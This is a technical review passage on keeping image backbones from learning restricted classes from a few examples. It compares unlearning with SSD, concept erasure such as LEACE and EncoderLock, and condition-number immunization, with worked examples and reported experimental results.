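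How well a backbone handles a class it never trained on depends on what else was in the training data. Foster and colleagues retrained networks to sort CIFAR100 images into 20 broad categories after leaving out all images of the sea. The networks still put 91% to 95% of sea images in the right category, which also contains clouds, forests, mountains and plains. Networks retrained without rockets put only 11% to 22% of rocket images in the right category, a vehicle category that also contains lawn mowers and tractors. This doesn't show that rockets would be hard to learn as a new class, because the test used categories the networks already had, and rocket images might still form a separate cluster. But the sea result shows that a network can handle an absent class well when it has trained on close relatives, and restricted classes often have close relatives among the permitted ones.

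The argument doesn't establish how much unlearning helps, which only experiments can show. Training on a class presumably improves the backbone's features for that class, so undoing that training should make the class somewhat harder to learn from a few examples.

### SSD against Learning to Obstruct

Zheng and colleagues compared SSD with their own method, Learning to Obstruct, which trains the backbone against a simulated few-shot learner. They applied both to CLIP, restricting one CIFAR100 group at a time. The table gives the average DropRatio over nine groups. The number of images is how many the defender had for each class; the user always had five.

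| Few-shot learner | SSD, 5 images | Learning to Obstruct, 5 images | SSD, 20 images | Learning to Obstruct, 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 1.09 | 11.99 | 2.98 | 20.04 |
| CoOp | 1.17 | 6.73 | 4.57 | 16.46 |
| Tip-Adapter | 1.07 | 10.16 | 3.55 | 10.69 |

With five images per class, SSD damaged restricted and permitted classes about equally, while Learning to Obstruct did far more damage to the restricted ones. This isn't a fair test of unlearning because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, SSD was not designed for so little data. Foster and colleagues used all 500 training images per class in CIFAR100. With five per class, the importance of each weight to a restricted group is estimated from only 25 images. CLIP has many millions of weights, so a large number will probably look specialised by chance, and SSD will shrink them, damaging permitted classes as well as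 restricted ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that SSD failed to unlearn the restricted classes without harming the others. The five-image results therefore show that SSD fails when data are scarce, but not whether a class remains learnable after successful unlearning.

The results with 20 images are more informative, because SSD then had some success, though it was erratic. With basic fine-tuning, its ratio ranged from 0.36 on one group to 7.62 on another. When Zheng and colleagues extended the comparison to 19 groups, SSD occasionally beat Learning to Obstruct. On one of the added groups, with CoOp as the learner, SSD reached 23.80 against 4.31 for Learning to Obstruct. But Learning to Obstruct had the higher average for every learner, and with five images per class it beat SSD with 20 on most groups.

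Zheng and colleagues take the comparison to show that their method makes classes "more difficult to learn back" as well as removing them. The DropRatio cannot separate those two effects because it only uses accuracy after few-shot training. One would also need the accuracy on restricted classes before that training. The claim would be well supported if both altered versions of CLIP started with near-zero accuracy on a restricted class and the user could recover the class from only one of them.

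### Few-shot learners on an unlearned CLIP

The best evidence that unlearning can hinder few-shot learning comes from *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri, 2025), a paper about testing few-shot learners more fairly. CLIP's training data almost certainly covers the classes in standard benchmarks, so a learner that does well on them may only be drawing out what CLIP learned in pretraining. The researchers therefore used SSD to remove the classes and then tried to teach them again, which is also the test a defender needs.

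They unlearned seven datasets, including dog breeds, car models, flowers, birds and aircraft, one whole dataset at a time. Each time, they gave SSD thousands of images of the target, along with images from three or four other datasets to preserve. They checked for general damage on five further datasets that SSD never used. The unlearning itself worked well. Average accuracy at recognizing the target classes from their names alone fell to 3.5%, and the weighted accuracy loss on the five check datasets stayed below 3 points.

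Kravets and colleagues then ran 13 published few-shot learners on the unlearned CLIP, with one to 16 labelled images per class. Accuracy fell by about 55 points on average across the 13 learners. CoOp's accuracy, averaged over all datasets and numbers of images, fell from 71.4% on the original CLIP to 15.4% on the unlearned one, an SGR of 78. This effect is much larger than the negligible one that the never-trained-on-it argument might suggest.

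They also built SEPRES, a learner that combines two existing ones, SEP and TaskRes. SEP tunes extra inputs inside both of CLIP's encoders, and TaskRes adds a freely trainable vector to the text features of each class. The table gives accuracy on the unlearned CLIP, averaged over the seven datasets. Random guessing would give about 1% or less.

| Few-shot learner | 1 image per class | 4 images | 16 images |
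|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 8.1% | 15.7% | 22.0% |
| CLIP-LoRA | 7.9% | 19.0% | 30.4% |
| TaskRes | 4.7% | 6.6% | 20.9% |
| SEP | 11.6% | 21.9% | 30.3% |
| SEPRES | 32.7% | 58.2% | 76.9% |

With the same unlearned weights and support images as the other learners, SEPRES reached more than three times CoOp's accuracy at 16 images. On flowers it reached 97.6%. This result alone shows that SSD did not secure the classes against a user with 16 images. SSD did lower SEPRES's accuracy, averaged over all numbers of images, from 75.4% on the original CLIP to 56.4% on the unlearned one, an SGR of 25. With a single image, SEPRES reached only 7.7% on car models.

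### What explains the difference

Zheng and colleagues found that SSD barely singled out the restricted classes, whereas Kravets and colleagues found that it severely impaired most learners on them. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Kravets and colleagues gave SSD thousands of images, so it could estimate which weights mattered to the target. Their task was also easier, because SSD had to separate dog breeds from flowers and birds. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it had to separate five CIFAR100 classes from the other 95, some of them very similar. Kravets and colleagues chose check datasets whose classes don't overlap with the target, so a defender can learn little from their small general loss about the effect on classes that closely resemble the restricted ones.

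The unlearning method also matters. On three of the datasets, Kravets and colleagues compared SSD with SalUn, which retrains the weights most sensitive to the target data. SSD cut accuracy on the target data to 2.4% and lowered accuracy on other data by 2.8 points. SalUn cut target accuracy to zero but lowered accuracy on other data by 36 points. That much general damage would surely make restricted classes harder to learn from a few examples, but it would make permitted classes harder to learn too.

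The learners' accuracy had already dropped sharply when accuracy elsewhere had fallen by less than 3 points, so general damage to CLIP does not explain the main result. Further damage does lower the learners' accuracy more. When Kravets and colleagues applied SSD more aggressively, until CLIP had lost 25% of its general knowledge by their measure, CoOp's average fell from 15.4% to 8.0% and SEPRES's from 56.4% to 48.9%.

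Frozen weights are another possible explanation. In Kravets and colleagues' experiments, CoOp leaves CLIP's weights fixed, while Zheng and colleagues let it update them. A learner that can repair the backbone should recover more. But CLIP-LoRA, which trains small corrections to CLIP's weights, averaged only 19.2% on the unlearned models, so being able to change the weights in this limited way was not enough. Kravets and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning, which would be the natural next test.

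That leaves how each learner builds its classifier. Many CLIP learners, including CoOp, obtain a class's weight vector by passing a prompt through the text encoder. If SSD has disrupted how the encoder processes the word "beagle", the resulting vector may be useless even if the image features are good. Kravets and colleagues similarly attribute SEPRES's success to its added vectors not having to pass through CLIP's internal layers. This explanation is incomplete, because TaskRes also has such vectors and did badly on most datasets. Each half of SEPRES was weak alone, and the experiments don't establish why the combination was strong. Whatever the reason, low accuracy with CoOp is poor evidence that the image features have lost the class.

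### A model that never trained on the class

Kravets and colleagues also tested the argument about models never trained on a class almost directly. They trained CLIP-style models from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out all dogs, all birds or all vehicles. For comparison, they trained a model on all of ImageNet and removed the same group with SSD. Then they ran the few-shot learners on both kinds of model.

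Models that had never trained on the group learned it poorly from a few examples. With 16 images per class, CLIP-LoRA averaged 13.6% over the three groups and SEPRES averaged 24.0%. These models represent the ideal result of unlearning, so their difficulty learning the classes counts against the strong form of the argument.

Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. First, the models were only about 50% accurate even on the classes they had trained on, so their general features were unlikely to help much with anything new. A backbone trained on far more data might do much better. Second, the learners were poor. CoOp averaged 4.3% with 16 labelled images per class, while the models reached 6% to 8% on the same groups using only the class names. Training on examples therefore lowered accuracy, which makes CoOp a poor test of what a backbone can support.

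Kravets and colleagues conclude that unlearning a group of classes and never training on it have similar effects, and for most learners the accuracies are close. In their two-dimensional plots of the image features, the group's classes overlapped in both cases, whereas they formed separate clusters in the full model. But SEPRES, the strongest learner, reached 41.8% with 16 images on the unlearned models and only 24.0% on the models that had never trained on the group. SSD had apparently left behind information about the classes that the weaker learners could not use and the plots did not show. Unlearning can therefore give a defender less protection than never training on the group, and even never training on it may not be enough to stop few-shot learning.

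Fang and colleagues examined how features vary in retrained models. In a model that had never trained on certain classes, the features of those classes varied along fewer directions than those of the other classes, and directions fitted to the other classes described them badly. In the original model, the two sets of classes were similar in both respects. So leaving a class out changes how the backbone represents it. This doesn't establish whether the change hinders a few-shot learner, because Fang and colleagues measured how well a set of directions reconstructs the features, not whether a classifier can tell the classes apart. An absent class becomes easier to learn if its features shrink toward a point of their own, but if several absent classes shrink toward the same point, a user can no longer tell them from one another.

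The easiest way to test whether the image features still separate the restricted classes is to ignore the text encoder and fit prototypes or a linear probe directly to those features. The test would compare the original backbone, the unlearned one and one trained without the restricted classes. None of these experiments did this. High accuracy on the unlearned backbone would show that its features still separate the classes, even if CoOp performs poorly on them.

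## Erasing the class signal from the backbone's features

Unlearning may leave a class's images clustered in feature space, so a defender can instead alter the features directly until they carry no information about the restricted classes. A head trained on the frozen backbone should then be unable to learn those classes. Researchers have developed this approach, called concept erasure, mostly for language models, usually to keep attributes such as gender or race out of automated decisions.

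### Making the class averages equal

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear head can do no better than giving every image the same scores if and only if all classes have the same average feature vector. The proof covers heads that compute scores $b + Wx$ from features $x$, with errors measured by a convex loss such as cross-entropy.

Half of the proof fits on one line. Write $\mu_z$ for the average feature vector of class $z$, and suppose that all these averages equal $\mu$. Then

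$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(b + Wx,\, z)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_z\left[L(b + W\mu_z,\, z)\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\left[L(b + W\mu,\, z)\right]$$

The inequality holds because, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, and a linear head's average score is its score at the average feature vector. The last expression is the loss of a constant guess that gives every image the scores $b + W\mu$. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if the classes' average feature vectors differ, some linear head has lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess.

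The theorem applies to expected loss, but not to accuracy. Suppose the only feature equals 1 for 90% of herons and −9 for the rest, while it equals −1 for 90% of storks and 9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, yet guessing "heron" whenever the feature is positive gives 90% accuracy. The loss doesn't improve because a linear head is most confident about the 10% of examples at 9 or −9, which it gets wrong. Real features are probably less lopsided, but a defender should still measure accuracy.

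To make the averages equal, a defender removes the directions in which they differ. With $N$ classes there are at most $N-1$ such directions. Many projections would remove them, and LEACE is the one that changes the features least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - A^{+}\,\Pi\,A\,(x - \bar{x})$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all features. The matrix $A$ rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction, $\Pi$ picks out the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ, and $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula uses only averages and covariances, so it requires no training loop.

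Belrose and colleagues tested it on short biographies, using features from the language model BERT. After erasure, a linear classifier could predict a person's gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### A worked example with prototypes

Suppose that herons and storks are now both restricted and that a backbone outputs two features. The average heron is at (1, 0), the average stork is at (−1, 0), and each class scatters around its average in a bell curve with variance 1 on each axis. A prototype classifier with plenty of support images is then right about 84% of the time.

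The averages differ only on the first axis, so the defender sets that feature to zero for every image. Both averages are now (0, 0). A user who computes prototypes from four images per class will still get two different points, typically about 0.7 apart on the second axis, because of sampling noise. With 100 images per class, the gap shrinks to about 0.14, but accuracy is 50% in both cases.

The defender, however, has to estimate the class averages from a sample. With five images per class, the estimated difference between herons and storks has a standard error of about 0.63 on each axis. If the estimate is (2, 0.6) when the true difference is (2, 0), removing the estimated direction leaves a gap of about 0.57 between the true class averages, which a user with enough images could exploit.

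### Permitted classes that need the same direction

Two permitted classes, ducks at (1, 3) and swans at (−1, 3), also differ only on the first axis. When the defender erases that axis, both move to (0, 3), and a user can no longer tell them apart, just as with the restricted pair.

The defender erased only the difference between herons and storks. A user can still tell herons from ducks, because those classes are 3 apart on the second axis. Making herons indistinguishable from ducks as well would require removing that axis, which would leave no features.

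A real backbone has many more directions. To hide all 38 classes of an ImageNet group from each other and from the remaining classes, a defender could treat the remaining classes as a single 39th class and remove up to 38 directions, about a tenth of the space in a backbone with 384 features. If the difference between two permitted classes points in a direction unrelated to the erased ones, their averages move only about 5% closer together. Erasure therefore mainly harms permitted classes that resemble the restricted ones. Shared directions would also explain why Zheng and colleagues could hardly obstruct blond hair in CelebA without obstructing brown hair.

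A better projection cannot keep ducks and swans learnable. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a variant of LEACE that also preserves the features' covariance with a chosen permitted task. The paper's theorem assumes that the directions the permitted task needs do not overlap with the erased ones after rescaling, but here they coincide.

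Holstege and colleagues also prove that if a user fits a new linear head without regularization (a penalty on large weights), all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions, so SPLICE has no advantage over LEACE. The proof requires that only one head fits the data best. With a handful of images and hundreds of feature dimensions, many heads fit equally well, so the choice of projection may matter somewhat in few-shot learning, although no choice restores a direction that the defender has removed.

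The conflict also applies to nonlinear methods. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that if the information worth keeping reveals the erased concept, no method can fully keep the information and fully erase the concept. In their simulations, a weak dependence between the two caused only a small loss.

How strongly classes share directions depends on the backbone. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erased gender from the features of several language models. With DeepSeek, a larger model than BERT, profession accuracy fell only slightly even when gender accuracy approached chance. They conclude that the trade-off between erasing gender and preserving profession accuracy may reflect what a particular model has learned rather than a necessary link between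 the two concepts. This is encouraging for publishers of large backbones, but the result relied on profession labels during erasure, and a publisher cannot label every permitted class in advance.

### Heads that are not linear

A head that can draw curved boundaries can still separate classes whose average features are equal. Suppose herons cluster at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and storks at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so a linear head learns nothing and prototypes are useless, but a small two-layer network could separate them perfectly. Tip-Adapter, a few-shot learner that classifies an image using the labels of nearby support images, could do the same if the support set includes an image from each cluster.

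Such structure does survive linear erasure in language models, and removing it does more harm to accuracy on other tasks. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used the same kind of biographies and BERT features. A nonlinear classifier could predict gender from the original features with 99.4% accuracy, where chance is 53.5%. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for a projection that makes the whole distribution of features, not just its average, the same for men and women. One version reduced gender accuracy to 55.9%, but it also reduced profession accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%.

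Later work has reduced this loss. Simai and colleagues train one network to compress the features into a new representation and a second to reconstruct the original features from that representation and the gender label. A penalty discourages statistical dependence between the representation and gender. Because the second network receives gender separately, the representation can drop gender and keep everything else. On BERT features, accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, while accuracy at predicting profession was about 74%. They prove that erasure is complete if reconstruction is perfect and the dependence is exactly zero, but training doesn't guarantee either condition.

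An erasure method's success against one nonlinear classifier is weak evidence that it will work against others. Akbari and colleagues tested earlier erasure methods against several kinds of nonlinear classifier and reported the result of the most successful classifier. Even against the most effective erasure method, that classifier predicted the erased attribute 8 to 14 points above chance. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless the defender knows in detail how the data are generated.

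These experiments hid attributes from classifiers with large training sets. A few-shot user has much less data, and a nonlinear head usually needs more images than a linear one, so linear erasure may hinder that user more than the experiments suggest. Quirke and Belrose (2025) provide some evidence from images in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. They applied LEACE to the pixels of three image datasets, which gave every class the same average image, and trained networks from scratch on the result. The networks still learned to classify the images, but more slowly and with a higher final loss.

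To measure the slowdown, they added up the loss as the training set grew. On a standardised version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, erasure raised this total by 19% for a simple network but by only 2% for ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network. Linear erasure thus delays a capable learner, much as CondNum, the method Li and colleagues tested, is meant to slow a linear probe's learning.

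Also equalising the covariances of the classes can make them easier to learn. Quirke and Belrose's exact method for this transforms each class differently, and ConvNeXt eventually learned to recognise the transformations, reaching a lower loss than on the original images. A publisher couldn't use that method in a backbone, because choosing the transformation requires knowing the image's class. An approximate version applies the same transformation to every image, but in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone.

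### EncoderLock

*Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes a more empirical approach. Its method, EncoderLock, changes a small number of the backbone's weights until newly trained heads fail on a prohibited domain, such as pictures of military vehicles. The heads should still work on an authorized domain, the data the backbone was built for. Ding and colleagues assume that the user cannot see or change the backbone and can only submit images and train a head on the features it returns.

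The basic version requires labelled images from both domains. It repeats the following steps for up to 100 rounds:

1. **Select weights.** The defender computes how sensitive the loss on each domain is to each weight, then divides the prohibited sensitivity by the authorized one. The 100 weights with the highest ratios join the set that the defender may change. This resembles SSD's selection rule, but limits the total to 10,000 weights.
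2. **Update them.** The defender trains the selected weights to minimise $L_A + \log(1 + \alpha L_A / L_P)$, where $L_A$ and $L_P$ are the losses on the authorized and prohibited domains and $\alpha$ is 1,000. This rewards a low authorized loss and a high prohibited one. If both losses are 0.1, for example, the second term is 6.9, and raising $L_P$ to 2 lowers it to 3.9. The logarithm keeps this term from overwhelming the first.
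3. **Train a fresh probe.** The defender initialises a new head at random and trains it on the prohibited domain, using the altered backbone.
4. **Check the result.** If the new head's accuracy on held-out prohibited images is below a chosen target, the process stops. Otherwise the next round begins.

The third step, which Ding and colleagues call self-challenging training, prevents the backbone from defeating the existing classifier head without erasing the class signal. If the backbone reversed the sign of every feature, for example, the old head would fail badly, but a new one could learn from the reversed features just as easily.

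In one test, the authorized domain was MNIST-M, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and the prohibited domain was USPS, digits from scanned mail. A new head on the original backbone reached 94.7% accuracy on USPS. NTL and CUTI, two earlier methods that did not retrain the head, lowered this only to 77.3% and 90.6% respectively, while EncoderLock lowered it to 17.8%.

A second version works with unlabelled prohibited images. The defender makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. A contrastive loss is low when copies of one image have similar features and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. The defender keeps this loss low on the authorized domain and raises it on the prohibited one, which makes the features of different prohibited images harder to tell apart. This loss doesn't use a head, so the defender doesn't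 need to train a fresh probe.

The third version needs only a description of the prohibited theme. The language model GPT-4 writes ten prompts on that theme, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turns them into 1,000 pictures. A vision model measures how similar the pictures from different prompts are, and GPT-4 rewrites prompts whose pictures are too similar. The defender uses the final pictures as unlabelled prohibited images.

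Ding and colleagues compared the versions on a ResNet-18. The authorized domain was ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and the prohibited domain was real photographs of military vehicles. The table gives the accuracy of newly trained heads.

| Backbone | Authorized domain | Prohibited domain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.59% | 60.55% |
| EncoderLock with labelled images | 94.17% | 11.48% |
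| EncoderLock with unlabelled images | 93.43% | 18.34% |
| EncoderLock with a description only | 92.86% | 23.69% |

The description-only result depended heavily on the quality of the pictures. With GPT-4's first prompts, before any rewriting, prohibited accuracy was still 38.61%.

The results varied more across datasets on a larger backbone, a vision transformer from Facebook. The labelled version cut accuracy on STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, from 73.50% to 10.53%, which is about chance. Accuracy fell only from 74.99% to 36.70% on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, and from 92.06% to 47.56% on the MNIST digits. The MNIST result is well above chance for ten classes, so the head was clearly still learning from the features.

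#### How well it holds up against other heads

Unlike LEACE, EncoderLock does not assume a linear head. Ding and colleagues tested 16 heads with one to four layers on a backbone intended for MNIST digits, with USPS digits prohibited. Every head scored above 99% on MNIST and at most 17.89% on USPS. In a separate test, accuracy on the prohibited domain stayed low even when the user had the whole prohibited training set instead of the usual 10%. Both amounts are far more than a few-shot user would have.

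Twelve of the 16 heads scored exactly 17.89%, which suggests that they gave every image the same label. The features may have lost the information about the digits, or their scale may prevent ordinary training from getting started. A user could find out which by rescaling the features or by classifying each image by its nearest labelled neighbour, which requires no training.

Ding and colleagues also propose counting a backbone as secure if a head trained on it does no better on the prohibited domain than a model trained from scratch, and authorized accuracy falls by no more than a set amount, such as 2%. A user interested in the prohibited domain would then have no reason to choose this backbone over training from scratch. They show that EncoderLock meets the criterion on three pairs of digit datasets.

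The criterion is sensible, but it is stricter for some tasks than for others. Simple digits are easy to learn from scratch, so even a fairly useful backbone could pass. A classifier trained from scratch on five photographs of a rifle would learn very little, so to pass, a backbone would have to be almost useless for recognizing rifles. The criterion also ignores the possibility that someone could switch to another public backbone.

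#### Damage outside the prohibited domain

High authorized accuracy shows that the backbone still performs its original task, but not that users can still learn new permitted classes. Ding and colleagues therefore tested the military-vehicle backbones on three other datasets. Accuracy fell more on weapons from a video game than on ordinary vehicles or animals. Heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced the backbone show that it originally relied on gun barrels to recognise tanks, and that EncoderLock shifted it to other parts, such as the tracks. This may explain the larger drop on weapons, because features that respond to barrels also help to tell firearms apart.

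The digit datasets include a more extreme case. With street-view house numbers as the authorized domain and USPS prohibited, the labelled version lowered accuracy on USPS from 92.7% to 19.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on MNIST, which was not prohibited, from 95.3% to 12.0%. The unlabelled version lowered USPS accuracy slightly further, to 17.1%, and left MNIST at 94.2%. Restricting USPS therefore did not require damaging MNIST, and a defender who sees heavy damage to a permitted task should try another method before concluding that the task shares its features with the restricted one.

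#### Domains and classes

EncoderLock restricts a whole domain, which usually looks different from the authorized one. The user's task consists entirely of prohibited images, so low accuracy means a head cannot distinguish tanks from artillery pieces, but it might still distinguish tanks from school buses. Restricting beagles while keeping golden retrievers easy to learn is a different problem, because both come from the same domain and share most of their features.

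Ding and colleagues' results suggest this would be harder. With MNIST digits as the authorized domain, they reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 photographs to 1.19%, about chance for 100 classes. On EMNIST, whose handwritten characters closely resemble MNIST digits, accuracy fell only to 32.04%, although chance is about 2%. EncoderLock was also less effective when the authorized and prohibited domains were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which share many features.

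### Earlier layers and fine-tuning

All of this assumes that the user sees only the final features. Anyone who downloads the weights can read the output of any layer. If the defender has applied LEACE only to the final features, the previous layer's output still contains the original signal, and the user can attach a head there. Merging the projection into the last layer's weights doesn't help, because the earlier layers stay the same.

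Belrose and colleagues describe concept scrubbing, a method for erasing a concept from every layer. The defender fits LEACE to the first layer's output, applies it, passes the edited features to the second layer, and continues through the network. The order matters because editing one layer changes what all later layers receive.

Scrubbing can greatly reduce a network's performance if the network depends on the erased information. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Parts of speech are central to language, and erasing a narrow group of image classes might do much less damage. Scrubbing also has the same weakness as linear erasure, since a nonlinear head may still detect the class at any layer.

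Fine-tuning is a bigger problem, because it can restore what the defender erased. In the heron example, suppose the defender erases the first feature by setting the last layer's weights for it to zero. The earlier layers still distinguish herons from storks. When a user trains the backbone together with a new, randomly initialised head, training moves those weights away from zero in whatever direction helps separate the birds. If the last layer has 384 inputs, the user has only 384 weights to relearn. Defences such as SOPHON and CLAMP are designed to make this recovery difficult, whereas Ding and colleagues rule it out by assuming that the user cannot change the backbone. That assumption is reasonable for a company that offers its backbone only as an online service, but not for one that publishes the weights.

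## Making the features slow to learn from

A defender can also leave the class signal in the features but arrange the features so that a head takes much longer to train. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, against users who train a linear probe on a frozen backbone. Li and colleagues later tested it under the name CondNum. The method only stretches some directions in the features relative to others, whereas linear erasure removes directions.

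### The condition number

Gradient descent trains a probe by repeatedly moving its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss may be steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The steps must then be short enough not to overshoot in the steep directions, which makes progress along the flat ones very slow.

The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest:

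$$\kappa(H) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

A condition number of 1 means that the loss curves equally in every direction, like a round bowl. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, a standard result limits how far the weights can be from the best weights $w^*$ after $t$ steps of a suitable fixed size:

$$\lVert w_t - w^*\rVert^2 \leq \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert w_0 - w^*\rVert^2$$

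The bound guarantees that each step removes at least a quarter of the remaining squared error when the condition number $\kappa$ is 4, but only 1% when it is 100. For large $\kappa$, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given reduction in error grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa$.

### From the data to the curvature

To see how a backbone affects this number, Zheng, Bai and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the backbone is a square matrix $\theta$, called the extractor. If the rows of $X$ are the user's inputs, the features are $X\theta$. A probe with weights $w$, fitted to labels $y$ by squared error, has the following loss, gradient and Hessian:

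$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X\theta w - y\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla L = \theta^\top X^\top (X\theta w - y), \qquad \nabla^2 L = \theta^\top K \theta$$

Here $K = X^\top X$ is the data covariance, up to centring and scaling, which measures how much the inputs vary in each direction. $\theta^\top K\theta$ is the corresponding covariance of the extracted features. The loss curves sharply in directions where the features vary a lot and is flat where they vary little. The Hessian does not depend on the labels, so the defender needs images of the restricted classes but no labels.

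One extractor has to serve both tasks. The defender wants it to make the restricted features vary very unequally while the permitted features vary about equally. Suppose the restricted and permitted covariances are

$$K_R = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_P = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Both condition numbers are 4. The defender chooses an extractor that doubles the first feature and keeps the second:

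$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta^\top K_R\theta = \begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta^\top K_P\theta = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The restricted condition number rises to 16 and the permitted one falls to 1. The table shows how many steps the bound requires to cut the squared error a hundredfold.

| Task | Condition number before | Steps before | Condition number after | Steps after |
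|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 4 | 17 | 16 | 72 |
| Permitted | 4 | 17 | 1 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the user may finish sooner. For this loss, gradient descent with a step size of $1/\sigma_{\max}$ needs at most 9 steps before the alteration and 36 after it. Both numbers are about half the earlier limits, so the slowdown is still about fourfold.

### How different the two tasks must be

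If the restricted and permitted images have the same covariance $K$, no extractor can slow learning on the restricted task without slowing the permitted task equally. Both Hessians are $\theta^\top K\theta$, so the two tasks have the same condition number for every $\theta$.

The formula also implies a more general limit, although Zheng, Bai and colleagues do not state it. For every direction in the input space, divide the restricted variance by the permitted variance, and let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest of these ratios. Then for any invertible extractor,

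$$\kappa(\theta^\top K_R\theta) \leq \frac{M}{m}\,\kappa(\theta^\top K_P\theta)$$

In the example, the ratios are 4 and 1/4, so the restricted condition number can be at most 16 times the permitted one, and the extractor reaches this limit. If beagles and golden retrievers vary in nearly the same ways, $M/m$ will be close to 1, and a defender can hardly slow the learning of one without slowing the other. Erasure has a similar problem when classes share directions.

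The defender needs the two tasks to differ in how their variance is distributed, and different main directions are only one way for that to happen. Zheng, Bai and colleagues write that immunization is impossible if the main directions of the two covariances, sorted by size, line up perfectly, which is slightly too strong. If the restricted covariance is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the permitted one is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, their directions line up. An extractor that shrinks the first feature to a quarter still raises the restricted condition number from 2 to 8 and leaves the permitted one at 4.

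### The definition and the training loop

Under the definition that Zheng, Bai and colleagues propose, an extractor $\theta_I$ is immunized if it meets three conditions:

1. **The restricted task is much harder to train.** The condition number $\kappa(\theta_I^\top K_R\theta_I)$ is much larger than $\kappa(K_R)$, its value when the user trains directly on the inputs.
2. **The permitted task is no harder to train.** The condition number $\kappa(\theta_I^\top K_P\theta_I)$ is no larger than $\kappa(K_P)$.
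3. **The permitted task still works.** The best head on the immunized features has about the same loss as the best model the defender could have trained without immunization.

The permitted task here is the one the defender pretrains the model on, so the definition doesn't cover permitted classes that users add later. Those classes may have a different covariance.

The defender could try to optimise the condition numbers directly, but this turned out to be unreliable in the experiments. Zheng, Bai and colleagues use two smoother penalties instead. For a matrix $S$ with $k$ nonzero singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_k$ and smaller dimension $p$, they are

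$$R_{\text{well}}(S) = \frac{1}{2}\sigma_1^2 - \frac{1}{2p}\sum_i \sigma_i^2, \qquad R_{\text{ill}}(S) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2k}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sigma_k^2}$$

The first penalty comes from earlier work on numerical stability. It measures how far the largest squared singular value lies above the average, so it is zero when all singular values are equal. In the example, the extractor lowers it on the permitted task from 3.75 to 0. The second penalty, which is new, is small when the average squared singular value lies far above the smallest. The extractor lowers it on the restricted task from about 0.27 to 0.016. A gradient step on this penalty enlarges every singular value of $S$ except the smallest by the same proportion, and shrinks the smallest.

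Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute $K_R$ and $K_P$ from the two sets of images.
2. Update the head for the permitted task by an ordinary gradient step.
3. Compute the two Hessians $\theta^\top K_R\theta$ and $\theta^\top K_P\theta$ for the current extractor.
4. Update the extractor to lower three quantities together: the loss on the permitted task, $R_{\text{well}}$ of the permitted Hessian and $R_{\text{ill}}$ of the restricted Hessian. Before this step, multiply the gradient of each penalty by the inverse of its own covariance.
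5. Repeat from step 2.

The multiplication in step 4 cancels a factor of $K$ in the gradient, which lets Zheng, Bai and colleagues prove that a small enough step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ always raises the restricted condition number, and a small enough step on $R_{\text{well}}$ always lowers the permitted one. Both proofs assume that the relevant extreme singular value is unique. They also treat each penalty separately, whereas the loop applies both along with the ordinary loss. As the researchers acknowledge, the guarantees may not hold for this combination, and the defender has to balance the terms by trial and error.

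### The relative immunization ratio

To score the result, Zheng, Bai and colleagues divide the change in the restricted condition number by the change in the permitted one:

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\kappa(\theta_I^\top K_R\theta_I)\,/\,\kappa(K_R)}{\kappa(\theta_I^\top K_P\theta_I)\,/\,\kappa(K_P)}$$

This relative immunization ratio (RIR) is 1 if the extractor changes both tasks equally and well above 1 if immunization succeeds. In the worked example it is (16/4)/(1/4), or 16.

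A test on house prices shows why the ratio should appear with its two parts. The restricted task was to predict a house's sale price and the permitted task was to predict its lot area. The method reached an RIR of 356, but it made the restricted condition number only 19 times as large, and the rest came from making the permitted one 19 times smaller. Optimising the condition numbers directly gave an RIR of 93 but raised the restricted condition number by only half, which a user working on the restricted task would barely notice.

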